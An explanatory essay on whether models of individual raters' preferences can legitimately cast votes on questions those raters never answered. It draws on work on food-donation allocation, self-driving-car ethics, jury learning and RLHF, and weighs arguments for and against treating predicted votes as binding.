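# Can Models of Individual Raters Legitimately Vote on Questions Those Raters Never Saw?

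## What it means to let a model of a person vote

Virtual democracy automates decisions by learning a separate model of each person's preferences from that person's past choices. When a new decision comes up, the system predicts what each person would choose and counts the predictions as votes. Its appeal is that people can form sensible opinions on far more questions than they have time to answer, and some decisions come too often or too fast to consult anyone. For example, a food charity has to send each donation somewhere the same day, and a self-driving car with failed brakes has a fraction of a second to respond.

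The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues suggested that models of people's moral values might vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea for self-driving cars. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues) applied it to food donations and describes the models as a proxy for "flesh and blood voters". People disagree about whether such a proxy can have the standing of a vote, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the models compute.

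### From answers to predicted votes

Each person, called a rater or annotator in machine learning, compares pairs of options and says which is better. In the food-donation project, each rater judged about 100 pairs of possible recipients, with seven facts about each recipient, such as the driving distance and the date of the last donation. Software then fits a voter model to each rater's answers. When a new case arrives, each voter model predicts its own rater's answer, which is called the predicted vote. An aggregation rule then turns the predicted votes into a decision. This can be majority rule when there are two options, or it might be the Borda count for a longer list, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it.

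The simplest voter model treats an option as a list of numbers and a person as a list of weights on those numbers. Person *i* prefers option *x* to option *y* with probability

$$P_i(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-w_i\cdot(x-y))}$$

Here *x − y* lists how the two options differ, and *w_i* lists the weight that person *i* puts on each difference. The model multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the products. A sum of zero gives 50%, a large positive sum gives nearly 100%, and a large negative sum gives nearly 0%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's recorded choices most probable. Noothigattu and colleagues used a slightly different curve with the same weighted sum. The formula also works for chatbot replies if the text is first turned into numbers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025)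 uses a language model to do that, then fits personal weights to those numbers.

Three invented raters at a food charity are judging where a crate of bread should go. It can go to a shelter 10 miles away that last received a donation four weeks ago, or to a pantry 2 miles away that last received one a week ago.

| Rater | Weight per extra mile | Weight per extra week of waiting | Sum for this case | Probability of choosing the shelter |
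|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.8 + 1.8 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Ben | −0.4 | +0.2 | −3.2 + 0.6 = −2.6 | 7% |
| Chloe | −0.2 | +0.7 | −1.6 + 2.1 = 0.5 | 62% |

The most likely answers are shelter, pantry and shelter, so the bread goes to the shelter by two votes to one, though none of the three people has heard about it.

The prediction for Ben is close to certain, but the other two are not. If someone asked all three, and each answered independently with the probabilities in the table, the shelter would win a majority only about 49% of the time. So even with perfectly fitted models, the designer has to decide how to count each model's prediction. The shelter wins if each model's most likely answer counts as a full vote, but loses with 1.42 votes out of 3 if each model adds a fraction of a vote equal to its probability for the shelter.

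### Pooling before or after the prediction

Most chatbot training runs these steps in a different order. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses, and developers pool all the comparisons and fit a single reward model to them. The reward model is a function that scores any response, including ones no rater saw. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Barreto and colleagues compare it to assuming a single user whose preferences are the population's average.

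The bread shows what the order can do. A reward model fitted to all the answers of Ana, Ben and Chloe would not be exactly the average of their three weight lists, but the average is close enough to illustrate the effect: −0.23 per mile and +0.5 per week, which comes to a sum of −0.37 and a 41% preference for the shelter. The pantry wins. Ben's dislike of distance enters the average at full strength, whereas a head count caps it at one vote. (It is not obvious that Ben cares more, either. Large weights can also mean that he answers more consistently, and the formula cannot separate the two.)

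A pooled reward model therefore contains a voting rule, though its designers may never have chosen one. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the standard method ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would. They also report a proof that when the reward model is restricted to be linear, it may rank response A below response B even though every rater prefers A. A majority vote over separate, accurate voter models would always rank A above B in that case.

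Modeling people separately does not remove their disagreements. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A pooled model can always give the majority's answer, which disappoints the 49% every time, or alternate between the two, which disappoints everyone about half the time. They propose giving different users different answers. That works for a chatbot, but not when one decision binds everyone, such as where to send a crate of bread. In those cases, individual models can only reveal the split, and the aggregation rule has to resolve it.

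In practice, pooled and individual models are not fully distinct. Noothigattu and colleagues had about 1.3 million voters, with some 14 comparisons each. Because a car could not consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, they averaged all the weight lists into one. In tests with two options, the averaged model picked the same winner 98.2% of the time as a count that added up sampled voter models' probabilities. One person's data can also affect another's model earlier, when the models are learned. Halpern and colleagues call a wholly separate model for each user infeasible when each has given only a few answers, so designers let the models share structure. Barreto and colleagues learn the features from everyone's data and fit only the weights to each person. A voter model of Ana built that way depends a good deal on other people's data, which matters if we want to call its output hers.

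### Three kinds of unseen question

An unseen question here is one that a rater never answered, though they have answered others. Predicting the views of someone who has given no answers is a separate problem. Unseen questions vary widely in how much they differ from anything the rater has judged.

The mildest kind is a new mix of familiar features. The data for the self-driving-car system came from the Moral Machine website, which described each possible accident by 22 features, including the number of each of 20 types of character, from pregnant women to dogs. A session showed a visitor 13 dilemmas, a small fraction of the possible combinations. The linear formula scores the others by adding up weights it already has. This assumes that the person's concerns add up in the same way, so that a doctor, for example, counts for as much when she crosses on red as when she crosses on green.

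Sometimes a familiar feature takes a value outside its earlier range. Suppose that none of Ana's comparisons involved a drive of more than 15 miles, and that the shelter is now 60 miles away and has waited 12 weeks. Her model is linear, so one week of waiting offsets six miles of driving at any distance. The formula gives a 69% chance that she picks the shelter over the pantry. She might well think a 120-mile round trip for a crate of bread absurd, but her answers give no evidence either way.

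The remaining kind is a consideration that nobody raised before. Suppose the pantry has started turning away families without identity papers. No number in *x − y* represents this, so the three predicted votes and their percentages stay the same as in the table. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge gaps of this sort in their system, whose accident descriptions leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. A language model with Ana's record in its prompt can at least respond to the news about the pantry. But her record doesn't mention identity papers, so much of the model's answer has to come from somewhere other than Ana.

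The output is a percentage whether the question involves a new mix or a new moral problem, so a reader can't tell from it which kind of question was asked.

### When a judgment is a vote

Suppose the charity's director sees the two-to-one result and thinks the pantry should have the bread. What she should do next depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities.

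The raters may be there to apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Ana's job is then to answer as the director would have. If the director disagrees with the result, the raters got it wrong, and the director has no reason not to overrule them. This is how Coyne reads OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

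The raters may instead supply evidence. Their answers then give the director a reason to *believe* something, perhaps that the shelter needs the bread more, or only that the community thinks so. She would be irrational to ignore their answers, but she may still send the bread to the pantry if she has better evidence, for instance that the shelter received a delivery from another charity yesterday.

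The raters may instead hold authority. In that case, who they are gives her a reason to *act* on their answers, even if she is convinced they are mistaken.

Calling the predictions votes means claiming that their total has authority, so that it binds even someone who disagrees with it. An election has this authority, since an official cannot set it aside by showing that the majority reasoned badly. Counting responses is not enough to make something a vote, because an opinion poll does that too and provides only evidence.

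Coyne suggests two conditions for raters to have this kind of authority and form a sort of "mini-legislature": the group must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the people who run the system must consent, if only implicitly, to being bound by the group's decisions. Taking the job does not by itself give raters this authority. The food charity's voters would not obviously qualify, because they are donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Their claim would have to rest on their stake in the outcome and on the charity's agreement to be bound. That may be enough, since Coyne's possible grounds for authority include consent and fairness as well as representation.

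The wording of the original questions matters too. Coyne gives "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" as one example of a request for evidence, whereas asking whether the system should be able to produce an output invites a decision. A voter model trained on answers to the offensiveness question predicts more testimony about other people's views, even if its designer calls the total a vote.

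The discussion so far concerns judgments that people actually gave. Coyne does place in the authority camp a 2022 method called jury learning, which models every rater in a dataset and lets whoever deploys it choose which raters decide and in what proportions. But neither of the two conditions settles whether a rater's standing extends to a prediction of what the rater would say. A reliable prediction of Ana's opinion is some evidence of her opinion, and so of whatever her opinion is evidence for. Authority is harder to transfer because it depends on who is speaking, and Ana has not spoken when the model answers. Much of the disagreement over predicted votes is about whether a prediction can have the rater's authority anyway.

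### Two senses of legitimacy

People who call a predicted vote legitimate may mean that the voters would have reached the same result themselves. Kahng and colleagues use this standard, though they do not describe it as legitimacy. They look for voting rules whose output on noisy predictions is likely to match the output on people's true preferences, and they treat the real election as the ideal that virtual democracy tries to approximate. Legitimacy in this sense is a kind of accuracy, and one can test it, at least in principle, by asking the voters.

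"Legitimate" can also mean that the procedure gives the people bound by it, including the losers, a reason to accept the result. Philosophers disagree about where that reason comes from, and a model's accuracy score can't settle the disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, some think the reason comes from features of the procedure, while others think it comes at least partly from the values that the decisions realise.

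A result can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Suppose a pollster forecasts an election perfectly, and the government cancels the election and seats the predicted winner. The winner is the same as if people had voted, but the losing side still has a grievance. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) discusses a version of this case, namely why a sophisticated AI process should not replace voting. Part of its answer is that voters determine for themselves how their preferences are quantified, with one vote per person, while an AI system assigns the weights in ways that are hard to interpret. Conversely, someone who knowingly appoints a proxy may be bound by a vote she would not have cast and have little ground for complaint.

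Whether people feel that a result is legitimate is a separate matter. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports interviews with participants in an experimental voting process. Some cared most about being able to see how people had voted. Another admitted judging legitimacy by the outcome: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

A result can be legitimate in both senses and still be bad. *Position* (2026) separates the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, because majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms. It also warns that "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice means aligned to the preferences of whichever raters the annotation budget covered. What looks like a perfect match with what "the people" would have chosen may therefore match only those few raters.

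## The case for counting predicted votes

Every case that comes up will be settled somehow, and supporters of predicted votes argue that counting predictions is better than what would happen otherwise. They don't generally claim that a model's vote is as good as a person's. Kahng and colleagues write that "we would ideally like to consult the voters on each decision", and they turn to models because that is rarely practical.

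### The argument from infeasible consultation

Allocating food donations is less urgent than deciding what a car with failed brakes should do, and is probably a more typical case. At 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, dispatchers match surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that can use it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations on a busy day. The researchers built voter models of 23 people connected with the charity and later tested them on 1,760 donations from five months of records. To vote on those donations themselves, the 23 people would have had to cast about 40,000 ballots, each ranking up to 380 organisations.

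That would have been technically possible. The records average about a dozen donations a day, and a keen group could answer that many questions by phone for a while. But most people would soon stop, and those who continued might not be typical. "Infeasible" therefore covers a range of cases, from the car, where nobody can vote, to decisions where voting would only be tiresome. The argument is weaker the closer a case is to the second kind.

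When nobody votes, somebody still decides. Before the project, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. No one had chosen this as a policy. The dispatchers went for what was convenient, and they tended to remember the places they had used recently. Conventional software would only move the problem, because a programmer would have to decide how many extra miles of driving a poorer neighbourhood is worth. Lee and colleagues point out that people who agree wholeheartedly on a principle such as fairness still tend to disagree about the thresholds and trade-offs that software needs. (They accept that an organisation may write the rule alone if it has a legitimate measure to aim at, such as minimising the volunteers' travel time. The argument is about cases where the aims conflict.)

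Noothigattu and colleagues make the same argument for ethics. Philosophers have argued for centuries about moral principles, so engineers have no agreed set to program into self-driving cars. The paper proposes using an "approximation as agreed upon by society" instead, a phrase borrowed from earlier work on fairness. This would be a last resort, used only after every technical way of avoiding a crash has failed and the law offers no further guidance. Designers could also add principles later, as people come to agree on them, and use predicted votes wherever those principles give no answer.

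Ordinary machine learning offers no neutral alternative either, because a platform that installs a standard toxicity classifier has in effect already held a vote among people it never chose. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes how companies usually build these classifiers. Several annotators label each comment, the company keeps the majority label, and the classifier learns to reproduce it, so minority labels are discarded before training starts. Keeping all the labels doesn't help much, since a pooled model still does best by predicting the largest group's label. (If the annotators give scores instead of a yes or no, the usual training pulls predictions towards their average, which is a different rule but also an unannounced one.) In the data the paper used, two annotators of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic at all.

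Supporters also think predicted votes have merits of their own. Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to support it, and note that democracies usually try to provide that reason by asking for people's input. Voter models apply that input to every decision. They may also be hard to manipulate. Someone could answer the training questions dishonestly to win one case, but the same model would also vote in many other cases that the person can't foresee. Lee and colleagues add that this needs testing in practice. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues hoped that the combined result might be morally better than any one person's judgment, because individual mistakes would cancel out.

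If all this is right, critics of predicted votes have to explain why the dispatcher's memory, the programmer's guess or the unannounced majority is better. They can't just object that a predicted vote isn't a real vote, because a real vote was never an option. This is a strong reply, but it shows only that counting predicted votes is the best procedure available, which may not be enough to make the results binding on people who disagree with them.

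### Opinion at scale: cars and kidneys

The self-driving-car system showed that the method could work with a very large electorate. Noothigattu and colleagues modeled 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, but they averaged those models into one, so a car in an emergency would use a model of society instead of the individual models.

They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters after the averaging. The averaged model gives each option a score, and it treats a random voter's ranking as those scores plus chance variation that is equally large for every option. Of any two options, the one with the higher score is more likely to rank above the other. So the top-scoring option wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. The Borda count and choosing the option with the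 most first places are both such rules.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends this result to other definitions of when one option is better than another. It suggests that a designer could justify a decision by citing the good properties of all these rules. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the voter models' weights are averaged before any of the rules apply. In the bread example, the averaged weights send the crate to the pantry under every rule, even though two of the three voter models favour the shelter.

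Noothigattu and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and acknowledge that they could not test how well the 1.3 million models predicted the visitors' collective choices, since nobody knows what the visitors would have chosen together. They tested the learning step on artificial voters. With 20 such voters and five options, models that had learned from 30 comparisons per voter picked the same winner as the true preferences 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. The real visitors gave only about 14 comparisons each. The artificial voters were also built to follow the weighted-sum formula, which real people may not follow. Kim and colleagues later predicted the visitors' answers more accurately by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that other people's answers help fill the gaps in each person's record.

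Around the same time, Freedman and colleagues applied lay judgments to kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but sometimes several sets tie. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the study had 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compare eight simplified types of patient. Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into a weight for each type, and the software broke ties in favour of the set with the highest total weight.

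The premise that some decision will happen anyway is hard to dispute here, because lay opinion is used only to break ties left by the medical goal. But the study is a poor example of predicted votes, because it produced one set of weights for society and no model of an individual worker voted. Noothigattu and colleagues also object to how the weights work. If 90% of people would put a young patient ahead of an old one, the two types get weights of 9 and 1. But the 90% measures how many people agree, so it doesn't show that they think the young patient's transplant is worth nine times as much. Even so, Noothigattu and colleagues count the study as a second proof of concept for automating ethical decisions.

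### People who built their own models

The food-donation project kept the individual models through to the decision. *WeBuildAI* describes sessions held over a year with three employees of 412 Food Rescue, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one was a couple who took part together) and six donors. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 random comparisons while thinking aloud. Those who continued then wrote a scoring rule, giving points to factors such as travel time and poverty rate, and 13 people answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the model learned from their answers. Finally, they looked at both models without knowing which was which. A researcher went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers, and the participant chose the model that represented them better.

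Ten of the 15 people who got that far chose the learned model, and five chose the rule they had written. One of the five, who ran a shelter and food pantry, picked his rule although it matched only 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers, so in his view they were the wrong thing to predict.

Kahng et al. and Noothigattu et al. both say that the learned models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly, but the project's own results are more mixed. On 50 fresh comparisons per person, the models matched between 56% and 94% of the answers, with an average of about 83% over the 14 people tested. The lowest score is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers noticed that accuracy was low for people who said they had applied their rules inconsistently.

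All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Almost everyone, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last. Because the researchers divided each group's share evenly among its members, the model of one employee counted about eight times as much as the model of one donor. The participants set these weights themselves, which raters for an ordinary classifier don't do, though a strict democrat might still dislike the unequal votes.

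The participants also did not want the count to be final. Kahng and colleagues describe the project's goal as an algorithm that makes the decisions automatically. But in the version the participants tried, the software showed a dispatcher the twelve top-ranked organisations, with their scores and each group's average ranking, and the dispatcher chose one. Nearly all the participants were glad that a person made the choice. One employee said that a computer would never know that the people at a certain place love peaches and make peach pies. Supporters can fairly cite the participants' approval, but it was for a ranking that advised a dispatcher rather than for a binding vote.

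All the participants said that the organisation's openness and its inclusion of several groups made them trust the algorithm more and see it as fairer. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Employees had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that the volunteers' models varied a great deal. They could have learned this even if nobody had counted the models' votes. Another volunteer accepted that the algorithm was fair, but she trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food, and she couldn't tell whether other people had put enough thought into their models. One donor thought the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, an advantage that a system run by strangers would not have.

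The people who eat the donated food took no part, which is an awkward gap in an argument that rests on the input of the people affected. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know nothing about how the donations reach them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. The researchers planned to include clients in a later version.

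The researchers ran the count on the five months of donation records and compared its results with the dispatchers' choices.

| | Dispatchers | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
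| Median distance per delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The predicted votes spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, with no extra driving. It is less clear how much of this came from the voting. Choosing recipients at random spread the food even more equally, with an index of 32, so almost any method that broke the dispatchers' habits would have evened out the numbers. The researchers did not compare the voting with the alternatives a charity would actually consider, such as a sensible rule written by the staff or a single model fitted to everyone's answers. The system was still a prototype, which participants had tried on a researcher's laptop, and *WeBuildAI* names deployment in the field as the next step.

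### Choosing whose models count

Gordon and colleagues address the unannounced majority with jury learning, in which the platform's operator openly chooses whose models decide. They tried it on an existing collection of 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and most people in the pool had rated only 20 comments.

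Twenty ratings are too few to model a person on their own, so the system learns from the text of the comment, the annotator's groups (gender, race, politics and so on) and the annotator's own ratings. It relies on group patterns where a person's ratings are too sparse, and uses the person's ratings to learn how they differ from the group. To judge a new comment, a moderator describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws twelve annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve. It repeats this with fresh draws and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. It can also show how many of the juries would have decided the other way, and the smallest change in membership that would reverse the result.

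On comments that no one in the training data had rated, the jury system's predictions missed an individual's rating by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, missed by 0.90. A version given people's groups but not their identities missed by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling people as individuals. The ordinary classifier's errors also differed more between groups. They averaged 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the jury system. This is good evidence for the supporters' claim that a pooled model represents some people much worse than others.

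Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. The proportion of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that in the pool behind the standard classifier, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. For the people on these juries, the standard classifier's average error was 1.05 points and the jury system's was 0.62. On average, 13.6% of the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. Verdicts tended to change on more divisive comments, where pairs of annotators disagreed about 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

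The moderators' choice of jury probably doesn't account for the whole 13.6%, because the jury system is also the more accurate model. When predicting the average rating of ten actual annotators, with no change to who was in the group, it missed by 0.27 points and the standard classifier by 0.41. Some verdicts would therefore have changed even if the moderators hadn't changed whose ratings counted.

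Gordon and colleagues also asked how legitimate a jury system would seem compared with a conventional one, measured by people's willingness to defer to it and accept its authority. They report this survey in a supplement rather than in the paper's main findings, along with a repeat of the study among ordinary platform users. Even a very favourable result would reflect only the views of people who run or use platforms, because the survey did not include the annotators whose models would vote. The platform was also imaginary, so the verdicts affected no real comments.

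### What the argument has to assume

Even if the alternatives are as bad as supporters say, a predicted vote is only useful if the person has a reasonably stable answer to predict. The food-donation project gives some reason for doubt. One volunteer sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones before deciding, while writing a rule, that size shouldn't matter. An employee emphasised travel time in her comparisons, but poverty and income in the rule she wrote. She ended up choosing the model based on her comparisons because it was more practical. Lee and colleagues regard this as people working out what they believe, which was what they wanted from the sessions. It also means that a model from the first session could have kept casting votes its person no longer agreed with. Eight of the 23 people left before the session in which participants inspected their models, but the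 test on past donations still counted those eight models.

The predictions must also be accurate on the cases that arise. The 50 test comparisons in the food project used the same factors as the training comparisons, so they show how well a model handles a new mix of distance, poverty and waiting time, but not how well it would handle a pantry that starts turning away families without identity papers.

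Supporters can accept many wrong predictions as long as the errors don't bias the result. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that much of the noise from careless or poorly informed visitors cancels out, and Kahng and colleagues prove something similar for the Borda count when each model errs independently. Adding more models doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

Finally, the system needs some permission to vote on a person's behalf. The participants at 412 Food Rescue came closest to giving it, since they knew what the models were for and helped to build them. Visitors to the Moral Machine gave no such permission. The website was originally built to study how people make ethical decisions, and Noothigattu and colleagues say they began their work when they realised the same data could be used to automate decisions. The annotators in the jury study had also rated comments for a different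 purpose, research on how views of toxicity differ between groups. Being unable to ask people doesn't remove the need for permission. If the charity can't reach Ana in time, it has to decide without her, but that doesn't justify including a vote in her name.

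## The case that only the person can vote

If Ana's voter model always gave the answer she would have given, many objections to predicted votes would disappear, but not all. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, considered a similar case. They thought it infeasible at the time to build language models that reliably track a person's judgments, but asked whether such models would serve democracy as representatives if they worked well. They concluded that using them "seems a bad idea" on first principles. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, similarly opposed letting AI-generated accounts of public opinion bind anyone, although they welcomed the same tools as a way for the public to learn about itself.

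At least four arguments support this position. They rest on different premises, so a reply to one may leave the others untouched.

### A forecast is not a choice

An election binds people, on this view, because each citizen has an equal share of control over the result. A citizen uses her share by casting a vote herself, and a forecast of that vote is someone else's act. A system that predicted everyone perfectly would therefore reach the right total without anyone having used their share. Similarly, a program may predict with certainty that a chess player will resign within two moves, but the game isn't over until she does.

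Destri defends the premise that voting is essentially an act in *What Do We Do When We Vote?*, arguing that to vote is to choose. The voter endorses an option in a procedure that her act helps to decide, and so shares in the authorship of the result, however small her contribution. Two other common views treat a vote as a report, either of which outcome the voter prefers or of which she judges best for everyone. If either is right, a perfect forecast contains the same information as the ballot, and it's hard to see what a count of forecasts would lack. Protest votes fit Destri's account well. Someone may vote for a fringe party that she doesn't want to win, just to send the large parties a message. A perfect model of her would pick the same party, but if the model voted in her place, she would not have protested.

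People who think votes are only reports can reject all this, but Arrhenius, in *Defining Democratic Decision Making*, describes a case that poses a problem for their view. A benevolent dictator always does what the majority wants, and would have done the opposite if the majority had wanted that. Arrhenius still doesn't count her decisions as democratic, because she alone decides whether to keep following the majority.

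A supporter of predicted votes can answer that software has no will of its own to impose. Arrhenius's remedy for the dictator requires a democratic method to deliver the majority's *expressed* will in every possible voting situation, whatever any ruler would like. A perfect system that nobody could tamper with might appear to meet this requirement, but an expressed preference is one that people have shown by some act of voting, and nobody has shown one on an unseen question. The supporter would have to drop the word "expressed", and whether it can be dropped is the point in dispute. Some democrats might be willing to drop it. *Democracy without voting* (Munn, 2019) outlines a system that keeps majority rule and the secrecy of citizens' expressed preferences but eliminates voting.

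### What taking part does

The argument from participation is that taking part in politics is good for the person who does it and changes what she thinks. Lazar and Manuali support both premises. They count the exercise of civic virtue among the purposes of democracy, and write that "one cannot develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent". They also object that systems of this kind extrapolate from an initial survey and treat people's preferences as fixed. Designers could partly fix that by consulting people more often. But according to Lazar and Manuali, people also change their views by dealing directly with opponents, and designers couldn't replace that. They consider this contact valuable in itself as well as for the better-considered views it produces.

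A perfect model doesn't escape this. If it predicts what Ana thinks today, it misses what she would think after an afternoon with the families who use the pantry. If it predicts what she would think after that afternoon, the charity acts on the result of a conversation that nobody had, and Ana, who still holds her old view, may well wonder where her vote came from. (Whether she has a settled view before anyone asks her is a further problem.)

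An experiment with 746 Americans gives some idea of how much people care about taking part. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), each participant helped divide AI safety budgets among four priorities in three ways. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

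Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap between 7.6 and 6.9. So people seem to have wanted to take part for some reason other than fear of being misrepresented, as one would expect if the argument is right. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". Others were glad of the help, and one found it hard to keep up with the AI agents.

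The evidence that people change their minds more when they take part themselves is weaker. Participants' own preferred budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. That difference is statistically significant but small. No group answered twice without a discussion in between, so part of both figures may be ordinary inconsistency. The other discussants were all AI agents, so no participant faced the human opponents that Lazar and Manuali have in mind.

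Supporters of predicted votes can reply that nobody could take part in everything, and that even if people could, a food charity's thousandth ballot would probably not improve anyone's character. This reply seems right. The argument for participation gives a society reason to keep plenty of occasions for people to deliberate and vote, but it doesn't show that every count has to be one of them. But the argument has more force against a government that would let predictions replace elections or referendums, because those are the main occasions many citizens have. It has almost no force against predicting labels for online comments, since rating comments never taught people much about being citizens.

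### Reasons, and who gives them

Votes affect other people, who may want to know why someone voted as she did. Ana can tell them and, unlike her model, can be ashamed of her answer. The argument from answerability holds that only someone who can give reasons and bear responsibility should have power over others, and that a forecast can do neither.

Revel and Pénigaud develop the point for language models. Citizens need to be able to contest a decision after it is made, which requires someone who will stand by a consistent account of it. Companies, churches and trade unions can do this even though they aren't individuals. A language model, however, can produce a plausible justification for almost any answer. Revel and Pénigaud admit that people rationalise too, but argue that people are liable for what they say and that principles mean something to them.

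But their examples of answerable people are elected officials, judges and soldiers, whereas ordinary voters vote in secret and owe nobody an explanation. Brennan and Pettit, in *Unveiling the Vote*, thought this was a serious defect of elections. On one ideal of voting, people vote for what they want, and two people who vote differently have nothing to argue about. On the other, which Brennan and Pettit associate with John Stuart Mill, a vote is a judgment about the public good, which Mill compared to a juryman's verdict. Two people whose judgments conflict must each think the other is wrong, so it makes sense for them to ask each other for reasons. Brennan and Pettit argued that open voting would encourage people to vote in ways they could defend, and that many modern societies could prevent bribery and intimidation without secrecy.

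National elections have nevertheless stayed secret almost everywhere. If secret ballots count as votes, a lack of answerability can't by itself disqualify a predicted vote. In one respect a simple voter model does better than a voter, because anyone can read from Ana's weights how she trades distance against waiting time, and most people couldn't say that much about their own choices. One small difference is that Ana could have explained a vote she cast herself to anyone she liked, whereas she can truthfully say that the predicted vote wasn't her doing. A stored model also loses the benefit of secrecy, because whoever holds it can look up how she would vote.

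For a public decision, the main worry is that officials could avoid blame. Residents know whom to blame when a city council votes for a bad rule. But if the council lets a count of residents' predicted votes decide, its members can blame the residents, even though nobody asked them.

### Representatives vote on unseen questions too

Members of parliament constantly cast votes that bind everyone on matters their constituents have never considered, and they often represent those constituents badly. Lazar and Manuali accept that AI agents could surely follow a person's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and say that the experiment is worth running. It seems odd, then, to let politicians vote on a person's behalf but refuse this role to a more faithful AI agent.

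The comparison with elected representatives does defeat the objection that nobody may vote on a question unless the people it affects have thought about it. But a representative's authority comes from being elected, not from predicting her constituents well. She also votes in her own name. If she supports a housing law that most of her constituents dislike, she can say she thought it was right, and they can say she was wrong and vote her out at the next election.

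Revel and Pénigaud, drawing on the political theorist Bernard Manin, think that counting a predicted vote as the constituent's own opinion makes it more dangerous. Representative government keeps a gap between what representatives do and what the people want, which gives people grounds to object. Revel and Pénigaud worry more about anyone who claims to match the popular will exactly than about representatives who fail to match it, because such a claim leaves opponents with nothing legitimate to say. An official who believes she already knows everyone's true opinion has little reason to listen to people who complain. More accurate predictions would make this problem worse, since they would make her belief more reasonable.

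So the comparison doesn't justify using predicted votes in binding public decisions, at least when nobody has appointed the models. It might justify using models that people had chosen and could dismiss, but that would be delegation, which needs its own defence.

### Why losers accept the result

Elections also have to give the losers a reason to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali argue that someone who has watched a majority vote and seen that she lost has a strong reason to accept the outcome, though not a decisive one, especially if she belongs to a group that always loses. Revel and Pénigaud add that the rules must be evident to everyone, and that everyone must be able to see that they are evident to everyone else. A show of hands meets this standard, but even a perfect prediction system might not, because the losers could check the count but would have to trust that the predicted votes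 were accurate.

In the *AI and Collective Decisions* experiment, all 181 participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and learned each time that the decision had gone against them. About half had earlier spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display that arranged other people by their predicted support for the proposal and played recordings of them describing their experiences.

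The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decision was smaller (0.34) and less certain. The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly affect their trust. Among people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so took losing harder.

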